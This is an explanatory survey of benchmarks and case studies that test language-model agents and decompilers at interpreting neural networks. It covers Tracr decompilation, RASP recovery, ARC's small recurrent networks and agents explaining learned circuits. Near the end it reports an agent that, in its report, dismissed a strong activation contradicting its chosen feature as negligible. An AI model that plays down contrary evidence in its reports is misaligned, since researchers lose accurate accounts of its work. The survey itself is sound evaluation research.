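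InterpAgent found the neurons in less than two minutes, while the human analysis took about a day. But the human analysis also covered how the attention head uses the MLP's signals, and tested this with activation patching. InterpAgent started with labelled groups of prompts, and its tests on the sparse model measured only what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the rest of the network.

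Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's main experiments used SAE features from ordinary Gemma-2 models. In these experiments, the agent can report that a feature has more than one meaning if different hypotheses do about equally well, as it did for one feature that responded to both code and scientific writing. This option is useful where features overlap, because an agent that must give a single answer will describe only part of what such a feature does.

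It is less clear that revising hypotheses improved them. A revised hypothesis ranked first for 79% of features when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But up to four revised hypotheses competed with one original, so a revised one would rank first about 80% of the time even if all five were equally good.

### Which tests have agents taken?

InterpAgent's work on sparse neurons seems to be the only case here in which an agent had to explain something and researchers could compare part of its work with an independent answer:

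| Test case | What its makers know | Who or what has worked on it |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed Tracr networks | The original program and its variables | Lindner and colleagues, by hand |
| Multi-circuit networks | Which component does what in each task | No interpretability method so far |
| SynthSAEBench | Every feature's direction and activity | SAEs and classifiers, and agents building SAEs |
| Weight-sparse transformers | A few circuits analysed by people | People, and an agent explaining single neurons |

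No one appears to have published scores for an agent on a network with both a known circuit and confirmed superposition. The compressed frac_prevs network comes closest to such a test. Multiplying its compression matrix by the matrix's transpose gives the overlap between every pair of labelled variables, so researchers could work out in advance which ablations would mislead an agent, then test whether the agent detects the problem. They would first have to check that the compressed network still follows its program, because the sorting network partly departed from its program.

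## Can a program be recovered from a trained network's weights?

The agents discussed so far explain networks in prose, which a judge has to interpret. A program is easier to check because one can run it and compare its outputs with the network's. Several groups have therefore tried to reverse the compiler's work by looking for a short program that performs the same computation as a network's weights. They have done well on weights that a compiler wrote. Results on trained networks vary from readable three-line programs to only a partial explanation of a network with 432 parameters.

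### Reading a compiler's output

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to reconstruct RASP programs from the weights of transformers that Tracr had compiled from them. Tracr can compile any number of random programs, so training data was plentiful. They generated each program by choosing operations one at a time, with existing variables as inputs. After discarding programs that Tracr could not handle, they had about 533,000, each 5 to 12 lines long.

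Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler resembles Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model. It takes in a network's weight matrices, each labelled with its place and function, and generates the program piece by piece, with the operation on each line coming before that operation's inputs. They tested it on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In one test, they gave it the correct earlier pieces of the program at each step. In the other, it had to continue from the pieces it had generated itself.

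| Result | Correct code so far | Its own code so far |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original program | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles without errors | 60% | 91% |
| Same outputs as the original program | 41% | 73% |

The paper's summary reports over 30% exact matches and over 70% equivalent programs, but these figures come from different columns. The second column matters more because someone studying an unknown network has no correct code to supply. Some of the inexact programs differ only trivially from the originals. One used the absolute value of a count where the original replaced negative numbers with 0, which gives the same result because counts are never negative.

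Matching a random program's function is also easier than it sounds. In a sample of 10,000 random programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other on 1,000 test inputs, so a decompiler that gets the details wrong still has a fair chance of producing a different program that computes the same function.

A more serious concern is that the decompiler may have learned only to recognise Tracr's output, not to interpret networks. Tracr translates an operation the same way every time, so a decompiler can learn which weight patterns match which lines of code without learning what attention does. A trained network that cannot attend to later tokens could produce the averaging in frac_prevs with a matrix of zeros instead of Tracr's truth table, because equal attention scores give equal attention weights. A decompiler trained only on Tracr's version would probably not recognise the matrix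 of zeros as the same operation.

Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge that compiled weights differ from learned ones, and suggest training a decompiler on compressed Tracr networks as an intermediate step. The decompiler's size is another obstacle, since theirs has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles.

A general-purpose agent can read weights written by a language model without such training. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), language models wrote the weights of networks that play the video game Breakout. Other agents then translated one of these networks, written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, into Python. These agents could analyse the weights but could not run the network or simulate the game. GPT-5.6 Sol could not write a strong Breakout network itself, but its translation matched Astra's network in every game state.

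This result is stronger than matching a compiler's patterns, but the weights were still unusually easy to read. Astra had set only 4% of them, and those had a median size of 10 and a maximum of 1,000. Weights that large switch a unit fully on or off, so the network behaves like a list of if-then rules. A network trained on the same game by reinforcement learning used nearly all its weights, and their median size was 0.08.

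### Rewriting a trained transformer

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, describes a method for ordinary trained transformers. The method first rewrites the whole network as a very large program in D-RASP, a RASP-like language with softmax attention, and then removes as much of the program as possible.

The rewriting works because the residual stream is a sum. Before the first layer, the stream at each position is a vector for the token plus a vector for the position. An attention score compares two positions, so it splits into four parts: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each part becomes a `select` with its own table of scores. The table that compares tokens with tokens is

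A = Eᵀ W_QK E

where the columns of E are the token vectors. A has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary, so a person can read it no matter how many dimensions the stream has.

Overlapping directions do less harm in such a table. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, their vectors are unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and W_QK multiplies by 10. The table then has 10 for each token with itself and −5 for every other pair. Softmax turns this difference of 15 into a factor of about three million in attention weight, so each token attends almost entirely to copies of itself. The table amounts to the rule "same token", although no token has a dimension of its own.

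The full program is so long because, in later layers, every route that information can take through the attention heads gets its own variable. Huang and colleagues shorten it by attaching a trainable gate to each part. They then train the gates, closing as many as possible while keeping the program's outputs similar to the network's. Each closed gate removes a part or replaces it with a constant. Finally, they try to replace the remaining tables and functions with primitives such as "same token" or "previous position".

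A decompilation counts as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program agrees with the network at every position where the network had to learn an answer. One network, with four layers of four attention heads each, finds the most frequent character in a string. Its full translation has 16,201,616 lines, which pruning reduced to three.

Another network learned to copy a string in which no token repeats. In the notation used for frac_prevs, and leaving out the rules for special tokens, its program is:

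```
prev = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
next = aggregate(select(prev, tokens, ==), tokens)
output = next
```

The first line records the preceding token at each position. The second finds the position whose preceding token equals the current one, and copies the token there. Suppose the network has to copy d, a, c and has already written d after the separator:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
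|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | d | a | c | separator | d |
| `prev` | start | d | a | c | separator |

The current token is the `d` in the last column. Only the second position has `d` in `prev`, so the network writes `a`. The same lines work for strings of any length, whereas a circuit drawn between particular positions would need a separate connection for each place where the match might occur.

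### When decompilation works

Huang and colleagues trained small networks on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested whether they still worked on strings of 51 to 150. They expected this ability to matter because earlier work had linked it to short RASP programs. A network that follows a short general rule should cope with longer inputs, while one that relies on shortcuts suited to short strings should not. The results fit this expectation:

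| Type of task | Tasks where a network generalised | Of these, decompiled | Tasks where none generalised | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The test somewhat exaggerates this split. Huang and colleagues required programs to match the networks on strings of up to 150 tokens. A network that breaks down on long strings may make erratic mistakes there, and a program would have to reproduce those mistakes to pass. When they compared programs and networks only on strings of the length used in training, some of the networks that had failed could be decompiled. Others still could not, so mistakes on long strings do not explain all the failures.

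The method can fail even when a network generalises to longer inputs, as it did on five of the languages where it was expected to work. Some failures come from the method's assumptions. For example, it succeeded on brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep but failed on those nested up to three deep, because the researchers could not replace layer normalisation with a linear step in that case. There is no evidence that three levels require a harder algorithm than four.

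A decompiled program can also contain parts that people still have to interpret. The program for brackets nested up to four deep begins by averaging over all tokens so far, as frac_prevs does, although nobody told the network to do this. It thus obtains the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start token. A learned function then decides which tokens may come next, and no primitive could replace it. Huang and colleagues worked out its rule by examining sample inputs. For example, another opening bracket is allowed if

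share of opening − share of closing < 4 × share of start token

There is only one start token, so its share of n tokens is 1/n, and dividing the other shares by it would turn them back into counts. After the start token, two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the left side is 1/4 and the right side is 1, so another opening bracket is allowed. The account is convincing, but people inferred it from the function's behaviour, much as an agent does with a function in FIND.

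Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, change the network instead. They regard overlapping features as a major obstacle to extracting programs from ordinary transformers, so they train a "Discrete Transformer" in a way that pushes it towards definite choices. They then use hypothesis tests and a search for formulas to turn it into a readable program. This approach is somewhat less realistic because it relies on a specially designed architecture and cannot explain an existing language model.

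Huang and colleagues' networks have up to four layers and perform one task each. They think language models as a whole are unlikely to reduce to simple RASP programs. But the copying program closely resembles the induction heads that researchers have found in language models, so these models may contain some subprograms of this kind.

### A network with 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, reports much less success on even smaller networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained transformers and recurrent networks, each with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The task each network performs is known, but nobody specified how the network should perform it.

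ARC has spent most of its effort on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Such a network reads one number at a time and updates its hidden neurons:

h′ = ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x)

Here h holds the neurons' values before the network reads the number x, and these values start at 0. After the last number, a third matrix turns h into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer.

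The smallest of these networks reads two numbers and has two hidden neurons and 10 parameters. By analyzing it, ARC arrived at a perfect version with weights of 1 and −1. After this version reads 3 and then 5, its first neuron holds ReLU(5 − 3) = 2 and its second holds ReLU(3 − 5) = 0. The score for position one is the first neuron minus the second, which is 2. The score for position two is the second minus the first, which is −2, so the network correctly chooses position one, the 3.

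The trained version does nearly the same thing. For some inputs its decision depends on a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2¹¹. This mismatch tilts the boundary between the two answers. From the tilt, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

The next network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries in the network's weights to shorten the analysis, and believes it more or less fully understands the network. The network with 432 parameters has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. ARC does not fully understand this one.

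Part of that network is quite clear. Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. Neuron 2 stores the maximum before the latest number, and neuron 4 stores how much the latest number raised it. For the inputs 2, 5 and 3, they behave approximately like this:

| Latest number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Three more neurons hold similar quantities, including the maximum with one particular number left out. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the maximum then becomes the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to design a network by hand. The network computes all ten of these maxima and is 99% accurate.

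But the hand-built network has 22 hidden neurons, and the trained one has 16. Most of the other 11 trained neurons have many strong connections, and ARC has not matched most of the trained neurons to anything in the hand-built network. ARC therefore has only a partial explanation of how the trained network solves the task, though it has a good one of how a network could.

### Testing an explanation against sampling

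ARC has an unusually strict idea of what an explanation must do. Given only the weights and the distribution of inputs, it should lead to an estimate of the network's accuracy, without running the network on examples. The alternative is sampling, in which one runs the network on N random inputs and counts the correct answers. If the true accuracy is p, the expected squared error of sampling is

p(1 − p)/N

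For the 432-parameter network, p is 0.953, so estimating it from 1,000 samples gives a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points. An explanation that uses as much computation as those 1,000 runs should give an estimate at least as accurate. A statement such as "neurons 2 and 4 track the maximum" cannot pass this test by itself, because it does not provide an estimate of p.

ARC proposes adding enough noise to the network's weights to change its accuracy considerably, then averaging a method's squared error over many noisy versions. This prevents a method from passing just because someone already knows that the original network's accuracy is 95.3%. To do well, the method has to predict how changes in the weights affect accuracy.

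On the smallest network, ARC's explanation easily beat sampling, which would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. On the 32-parameter network, the two were about equal. ARC says that matching sampling on the 432-parameter network would be a major breakthrough, and offers this as an open challenge.

A second test, surprise accounting, is meant to identify full understanding. It adds up the bits of surprise in everything checked for the explanation and any surprise that remains about the accuracy. For the 10-parameter network, ARC checked the signs of all the weights and the sizes of four of them (14 bits), compared pairs of coefficients in four regions (4 bits), and confirmed two near-equalities to one part in 2¹¹ (22 bits). The 40-bit total should be no more than the amount of optimisation that selected the network, and ARC finds it plausible that the two match. In a deeper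 network, checking every region separately would not count as understanding, because the number of regions, and so the surprise, would grow exponentially.

These tests may demand more than most people mean by an explanation. An engineer can understand an algorithm well without being able to predict how often rounding errors make its answer wrong. A calculation can also estimate accuracy very well without giving anyone insight into the algorithm. ARC partly concedes this, describing its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not as interpretability. Failing to beat sampling therefore shows that approximations which look harmless in five neurons have not added up to an account of the whole network, though ARC's account of the neurons could still be correct.

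### Later attempts

Readers attempted the challenge when ARC posted it. One modelled the activity of four neurons using the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest had appeared. The model accounted for about 99% of the variation in that activity. But this reader had only a partial idea of how the weights produced the pattern, and had not yet examined most of the other neurons.

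Another reader, Martin Keane, found that setting all the inputs except the two largest to zero raised the network's accuracy to 100%. The smaller numbers therefore cause its mistakes, although they should not affect the answer. Ablating almost any neuron severely reduced accuracy. Keane later described how the hidden neurons together encode the position of the second-largest number. Another commenter asked whether this account could be used to estimate accuracy, which would require deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane replied with a new approach based on which neurons are active at each step. Once these are known, the whole calculation becomes linear and much easier to study. Neither reader appears to have produced an estimate that matches sampling.

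ARC has since made progress on untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) gives formulas that estimate the average output of a wide, randomly initialised MLP more accurately than sampling does. The advantage disappears as depth increases, and ARC is running a contest with AIcrowd to find better methods. AIcrowd describes doing the same for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

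An entrant who goes by jamesrahenry reports in *predicting a network without running* (2026) that language-model agents ran most of the experiments in nearly every late write-up for this contest, with people directing and checking them. Methods based on clever sampling led the first phase, in which each network had 32 layers of 256 neurons. One team calculated that even a perfect version of the standard formula method would have placed about fifth. This is one participant's account, written before the final results.

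The contest tests whether people and agents can calculate what a random network will do. Because a random network has no algorithm to discover, the contest cannot show whether an agent would do better than ARC on the 432-parameter network. Nobody appears to have published a result from an agent on that network.

### Knowing the task

A known task can have many mechanisms, and people tend to think of the one they would write themselves. The sorting network that Huang and colleagues decompiled writes its answer one number at a time, looking each time for the smallest number larger than the one it has just written. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, it writes 4, then 9, 10 and 15. The RASP sorting program instead counts smaller numbers. On another task, copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, two networks yielded different programs.

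Some networks may have no program of the expected kind. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* discusses an older contest in which Stephen Casper trained a transformer on labels from a short secret function and asked others to find the function. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn had already found the function behind a companion image network. They did not recover pseudocode from the transformer's weights, but they made a strong case that looking for it was not tractable.

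The 90% agreement that Huang and colleagues require is, on its own, a weak test of whether a recovered program captures the network's mechanism, because any correct program for the task will agree with a network that is nearly always right. Their evidence is stronger than the threshold suggests, since they obtained each program by cutting down the network's own computation. An agent free to write any program could describe ARC's 432-parameter network as "return the position of the second-largest number" without looking at the weights, and that program would match the network on 95.3% of inputs. A grader could tell that the agent had described the task and not the network only from the other 4.7%, where the network is wrong.

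## Can agents explain circuits that training produced?

Two studies have tested agents on learned circuits in language models. In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues compared an agent's explanations of six circuits with those published by human researchers. In June, Khan and colleagues ran HyVE, the agent they had tested on semi-synthetic circuits, on an addition circuit in Meta's Llama-3-8B. Nobody specified these circuits in advance, so both groups needed a substitute for a known answer, and the accuracy of their scores depends on that substitute.

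### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues chose tasks in which a language model completes a short prompt:

| Task | What the model has to supply | Model | Components | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Mary, after John gives a drink to someone | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 |
| Indirect object | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 |
| Greater-than | An end year later than a war's start year | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 |
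| Acronyms | The O in CEO | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 |
| Coloured objects | The colour of one of several objects | GPT-2 medium | 27 | 3 |
| Entity tracking | What a particular box contains | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 |

Researchers had already divided each circuit into groups of components that do the same job. In the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small, for example, one group detects that John occurs twice, another keeps later heads from attending to John, and a third copies the name Mary to the end of the sentence.

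The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1. It received the list of components and 20 prompts and studied each component separately. It could patch activations, read attention weights and apply the logit lens, and it could write new prompts for these experiments. On average it made 14.2 tool calls per component over 4.5 rounds. Claude then sorted the components into groups based on the agent's descriptions and described what each group does.

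Three scores measure how closely the agent's work matches the published analyses. For component accuracy, a judge (GPT-5) reads the agent's description of one component and picks the best match among the human descriptions of the circuit's groups. The score is the share of components matched to the right group. For group accuracy, the judge does the same with the agent's description of a whole group. The score is the share of that group's components that belong to the human group the judge picked, averaged over groups. Assignment accuracy uses only the groupings. It pairs the agent's groups with the human groups to give the largest overlap, and counts the components in that overlap.

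Suppose people put components 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 4 and 5 in another, while the agent puts 1 and 2 together and 3, 4 and 5 together. The best pairing of the agent's groups with the human groups places four of the five components correctly, so assignment accuracy is 0.8. If the judge matches the agent's two descriptions to the corresponding human groups, group accuracy is the average of 2/2 and 2/3, or 0.83.

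The agent scored fairly high on these measures but usually did not match perfectly. Some of the circuits make a high score easy to get. In the greater-than circuit, all eight heads belong to one group and all four MLPs to the other, so knowing a component's type is enough to place it. In the entity-tracking circuit, 40 of the 64 components belong to a single group, so an agent that described every head as fetching the contents of the box would score 62.5% on component accuracy.

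Haklay and colleagues also gave Claude the results of a fixed set of experiments and asked for an explanation in a single pass, with no chance to request more. This did about as well as the agent.

One possible reason is that the agent learned little from its extra experiments. Another is that the scores cannot measure what it learned. On one of the heads that copy the recipient's name in GPT-2 small, the agent tried other verbs, sentences with three people, and sentences about companies. It concluded that the head works for human names but not for companies. This claim is more specific than the published one, and possibly better, but the judge can only match it to the human description, which a vaguer answer would also have matched. Haklay and colleagues consider the agent's ability to refine a hypothesis a key advantage, and accept that their scores do not reward it.

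There is some evidence from known circuits that experiments help a little. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation stage from HyVE, the quality of Claude's descriptions fell from 0.58 to 0.51, while GPT-5.4's barely changed.

*Automating interpretability with agents*, a post on LessWrong, reports a similar tie for features that sparse autoencoders had learned from a language model. Its agent could test hypotheses and steer the model, but it only matched Delphi, a library that prompts a language model to explain a feature from texts that activate it. Human experts with a full set of tools scored lower than both. Either the experts explained the features less well than the automated methods did, or the score measures something other than a good understanding of the feature.

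### Errors in the human answer key

The agent sometimes had good reason to disagree with the published analyses. One head in Pythia-160M is labeled a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues ran the head on 150 examples of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in 42% of cases, which is far above chance and gives the label some basis, but is too low for the label to describe what the head does most of the time.

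They found a larger problem in the entity-tracking circuit. Its 40 "value fetcher" heads are supposed to attend to the object in the box that the prompt asks about and copy it to the end of the prompt. In a test on 500 prompts, only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the correct object on more than half of the prompts. The best head did so on 90% of prompts and the worst on 2%. For five of the heads, the logit lens showed a wrong object from the prompt as the top word more than half the time.

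The label could still fairly summarize what the heads do together. But an agent has to describe them one at a time, and an accurate description of a head that rarely attends to the correct object may not match the label. This mismatch is much less likely in a semi-synthetic network, where training enforces the assigned roles.

### Did the model remember the answer?

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the well-known indirect-object circuit from memory, without web access or experiments. The answer they print identifies heads by layer and number, and puts 16 of the 18 on their list in the right groups. It omits the two heads that work against the correct name, and adds two wrong heads to the group that detects repeated names. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled much of the circuit, but less accurately.

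The agent's reports gave little sign that Claude knew the circuit. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms. Its explanations were also imperfect, even though it could recite most of the answer when asked.

A model can also guess how a circuit works. Claude did not recognise the entity-tracking circuit, but when asked how such a circuit might work, it suggested that early heads link each object to its box, middle layers store the links, and late heads find the right box and copy its contents. This broadly matches the published analysis. Only a few kinds of behaviour have published circuits, and most involve finding a word and copying it, so a well-informed guess has a good chance of being right.

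To find out whether the agent relied on its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of its experiments on the indirect-object circuit. They shuffled the numbers in each result and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

shown result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The agent sees the real data when α is 0 and only noise when α is 1. An agent that only recites what it remembers should score about the same at every α.

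Both the agent and the single-pass method got much worse once α exceeded 0.7, so memory alone does not explain their scores. Below that level, the noise had little effect. Claude may have been filling the gaps from memory, or the real pattern may still have been visible. Suppose a head gives Mary 0.8 of its attention, and the shuffling moves that 0.8 to "store". At α = 0.6, the agent sees about 0.32 on Mary and 0.48 on "store", which is misleading. But if the shuffling moves the weight to a different word in each prompt, the recipient's name keeps its 0.32 every time, and an agent that compares prompts can pick it out.

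The test also cannot rule out that memorization helped with the real data. A model that has partly memorized the answer might use it to choose between two interpretations of a clear result, yet still follow evidence that contradicts it. It is safer to use circuits whose descriptions cannot have been in the model's training data.

### Scoring groups by swapping weights

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no human explanation. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should change the model's predictions very little. They swap the weights for where a head attends separately from those for what it copies, and define the distance between two heads as

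d = ½ (D_attend + D_copy)

Each D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's predicted probabilities before and after a swap, which is 0 if nothing changes. This distance was averaged over 40 prompts for every pair of heads in a circuit.

A good set of groups should put heads with small distances together. The silhouette score measures this for each head:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.20 and b is 0.25, then s is 0.2. A negative score means that the head resembles another group more than its own. The averages for each circuit were as follows:

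| Circuit | Random groups | Human groups | Agent | Single pass | Agreement with human groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

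The last column gives the rank correlation between this score and assignment accuracy across groupings. A value of 1 means both put the groupings in the same order, and 0 means no relationship. The greater-than circuit is not included, probably because all its heads belong to one group, so there is no other group for them to differ from.

The human groups scored higher than random ones on every circuit, which suggests that the score measures something real. The agent's groups also beat random ones, but on average they scored lower than the human groups on every circuit. Results varied a lot between runs. On acronyms, the agent's best grouping scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the human one. Without a known circuit, one can't tell whether the agent found better groups there than the experts did or the score favours groupings that are wrong.

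Another weakness is that the score covers only the grouping, so an agent could sort the heads perfectly and describe every group wrongly without losing any points. Two heads that the model hardly uses would also look alike, because swapping their weights would change almost nothing, whatever each head computes. Haklay and colleagues present the score as a proof of concept that complements comparisons with experts.

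### An addition circuit in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues avoided published explanations by choosing a circuit whose components nobody had yet described. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) had asked how little of Llama-3-8B's computation is enough to complete sums such as "42+20+15=". They first prevented tokens from exchanging information in the early layers, by replacing each token's internal state with its average over many sums containing the same token at that position. The model kept its accuracy when they did this for up to about half of its 32 layers. They found that in the remaining layers, only the last token needs to read from the others, and only in two layers.

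In the reduced model, the last token therefore collects the three numbers in two middle layers and does the rest of the calculation alone. The reduced model correctly answered 99.5% of the sums that the full model answered correctly. It did much worse on some other calculations, scoring 31.2% on sums of the form A − B + C, for example, so this is a circuit for a fairly narrow task.

Khan and colleagues, who share an author with that study, selected ten components and worked out their roles from experiments on 99 sums, all of which the model answered correctly. Heads and layers are numbered from 0:

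| Component | Role in the answer key | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, head 21 | Brings A to the last token | 19.2% |
| Layer 15, head 13 | Brings B to the last token | 37.4% |
| Layer 15, head 3 | Brings C to the last token | 74.7% |
| Layer 15, head 31 | Backup for C | 98.0% |
| Layer 16, head 1 | Second backup for C | No drop |
| Layer 20, MLP | Builds features used in the calculation | 73.7% |
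| Layer 29, MLP | Reflects the answer but is redundant | 100% |
| Layer 31, MLP | Reflects the answer but is redundant | 99.0% |
| Layer 26, head 3 | Reflects the answer but is redundant | 100% |
| Layer 28, head 18 | Reflects the answer but is redundant | 100% |

The backups are hard to detect because removing either one alone does almost nothing. Their effect appears only when the heads they back up are also removed. Without the main head for C, accuracy is 74.7%. Removing the first backup as well lowers it to 41.4%, and removing the second lowers it to 12.1%.

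HyVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked out the role of the second backup with two experiments. The head attends mostly to C, so the agent first guessed that it was a main route for C. It rejected that guess after removing the head caused no loss of accuracy. It then hypothesized that the head is a backup, so removing it would reduce accuracy only if the other two heads for C were also missing. The agent removed all three, accuracy fell considerably further, and it accepted the hypothesis. InterpBench networks seldom require a second experiment of this kind.

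### Signals that are not causes

Three people rated each description, and the majority decided:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

The order is surprising because Gemini had the best descriptions and task accuracy on the semi-synthetic circuits. With half a point for each partly correct description, Claude scores 0.90 here, GPT-5.4 0.75 and Gemini 0.20. Claude and GPT-5.4 both scored below 0.6 in the benchmark, but their higher scores here don't show that the learned circuit is easier, because the graders were different and the benchmark counted the lower of two judges' scores instead of a majority vote.

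Khan and colleagues trace Gemini's mistakes to a habit of treating a signal that correlates with the answer as a cause of it. The MLP in layer 31 is easy to mistake for the component that writes the answer. Removing it lowers accuracy by only one percentage point, but when they applied the logit lens to its output, the correct sum was among the top five words for 56.6% of the prompts. The lens also gives almost equally high scores to A, B and C themselves and to sums of two of them. The sparse autoencoders in Pando likewise identified features whether or not the model's decision used them.

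Four of the ten components carry misleading signals of this type, and two are backups. Gemini was wrong about seven components, so it was wrong about at least one of the others, which matter in the ordinary way.

The semi-synthetic benchmark could not have revealed this habit. Every component on its lists affects the output, so an agent that assumes any signal it finds is causal will usually be right. An agent that made the same assumption about the addition circuit would be wrong about four components. Gemini's high score on the benchmark is compatible with its low score here, because both tests involve finding out what a component represents, but only the addition circuit also requires checking whether the model uses it.

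This weakness of the benchmark would be fairly easy to fix. Components outside the circuit in an InterpBench network can still carry information about the answer to the task. Researchers could give agents some of these components along with those in the circuit, and ask which ones the network uses. The correct choice would be known by construction. Adding known backup components would take more work, because training would have to produce components that matter only when others are missing.

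The case study supports only limited conclusions because it covers one circuit and three models. A gap as large as 8 correct against 1 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the ten components were independent, but they are not, since an agent that misreads the logit lens once will probably misread it again. The difference between Claude and GPT-5.4 is too small to mean much.

The researchers also wrote the answer key themselves, and they chose components that would test whether an agent can separate causes from correlated signals. Gemini might have scored higher on a different selection. The key may also be wrong to call the MLPs in layers 29 and 31 redundant. The reported evidence comes from interventions on one MLP at a time, and this type of experiment also makes the backup heads look unimportant. If each MLP compensates for the loss of the other, the key is wrong about both.

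However, memorization is less of a concern than with the six published circuits, because the study by Mamidanna and colleagues appeared after the three models' reported training cutoffs and did not give the roles of individual components. A model could still guess that some heads carry numbers to the end of the sum, but it could not infer from that which head is the second backup for C.

### Searching for learned features

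*SAEScientist-Bench*, from September 2026, tests newer models on a different task. The agent gets a concept, such as Portuguese text or clinical symptoms, and has to find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 that a sparse autoencoder learned from one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT. It writes some texts that express the concept and some that don't, sees which features they activate, compares candidates and submits one. Ten agents attempted each of the 20 concepts three times.

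The benchmark compares each choice with a feature selected by people. Rank measures how prominent the feature is among all the features active on texts about the concept, with 100 for a tie with the human choice. Selectivity measures how well the feature separates those texts from others, including confusable ones such as an English text about Portuguese. For steering, the evaluators add the feature's direction to the model's internal state while it writes, and a judge rates how far the output moves towards the concept. These are the average scores of four of the agents:

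| Choice made by | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The best agents come close to people on selectivity but reach only about half the human score on steering. The weak steering result looks like Gemini's problem with the addition circuit, but the comparison is not quite fair to the agents because they could only measure activations during the search. Since they couldn't steer the model, they had to choose a causal feature using correlations alone. An agent with HyVE's tools could have tested its candidates first.

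The agents' records also contain mistakes that better tools would not prevent. When looking for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 tested its candidate on the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The candidate responded more strongly to the English version (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81), but the agent submitted it anyway. GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms that responded strongly (70.25) to a medical history without any symptoms, and dismissed this response as negligible in its report. Both agents had seen the evidence against their choice, much as GPT-4 had with the tanh function in FIND.

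Other tests worked as intended. When looking for a feature for cats, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that scored 32.92 on sentences about cats but also scored 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter". It concluded that the candidate detects the letters "cat", rejected it, and then found the feature that people had selected.

The score can undervalue a good alternative because part of it depends on agreement with a human choice. The feature GPT-5.6 Sol chose for Portuguese separated the texts perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the human choice (88.8 against 85.0). But it responds weakly, so its rank score was 4.0 and its overall score was 64.2, compared with 95.0 for the human choice. Whether it is a worse answer depends on what the feature is for.

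### What would measure transfer?

Transfer means that agents that do well on built circuits also do well on learned ones. Khan and colleagues came closest to measuring it, since they ran the same agent on both. But they compared only three models, which can finish in just six orders, so the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. The rankings they found did not match, which shows that a good score on built circuits does not guarantee a good score on a learned one, but not how often the two scores disagree.

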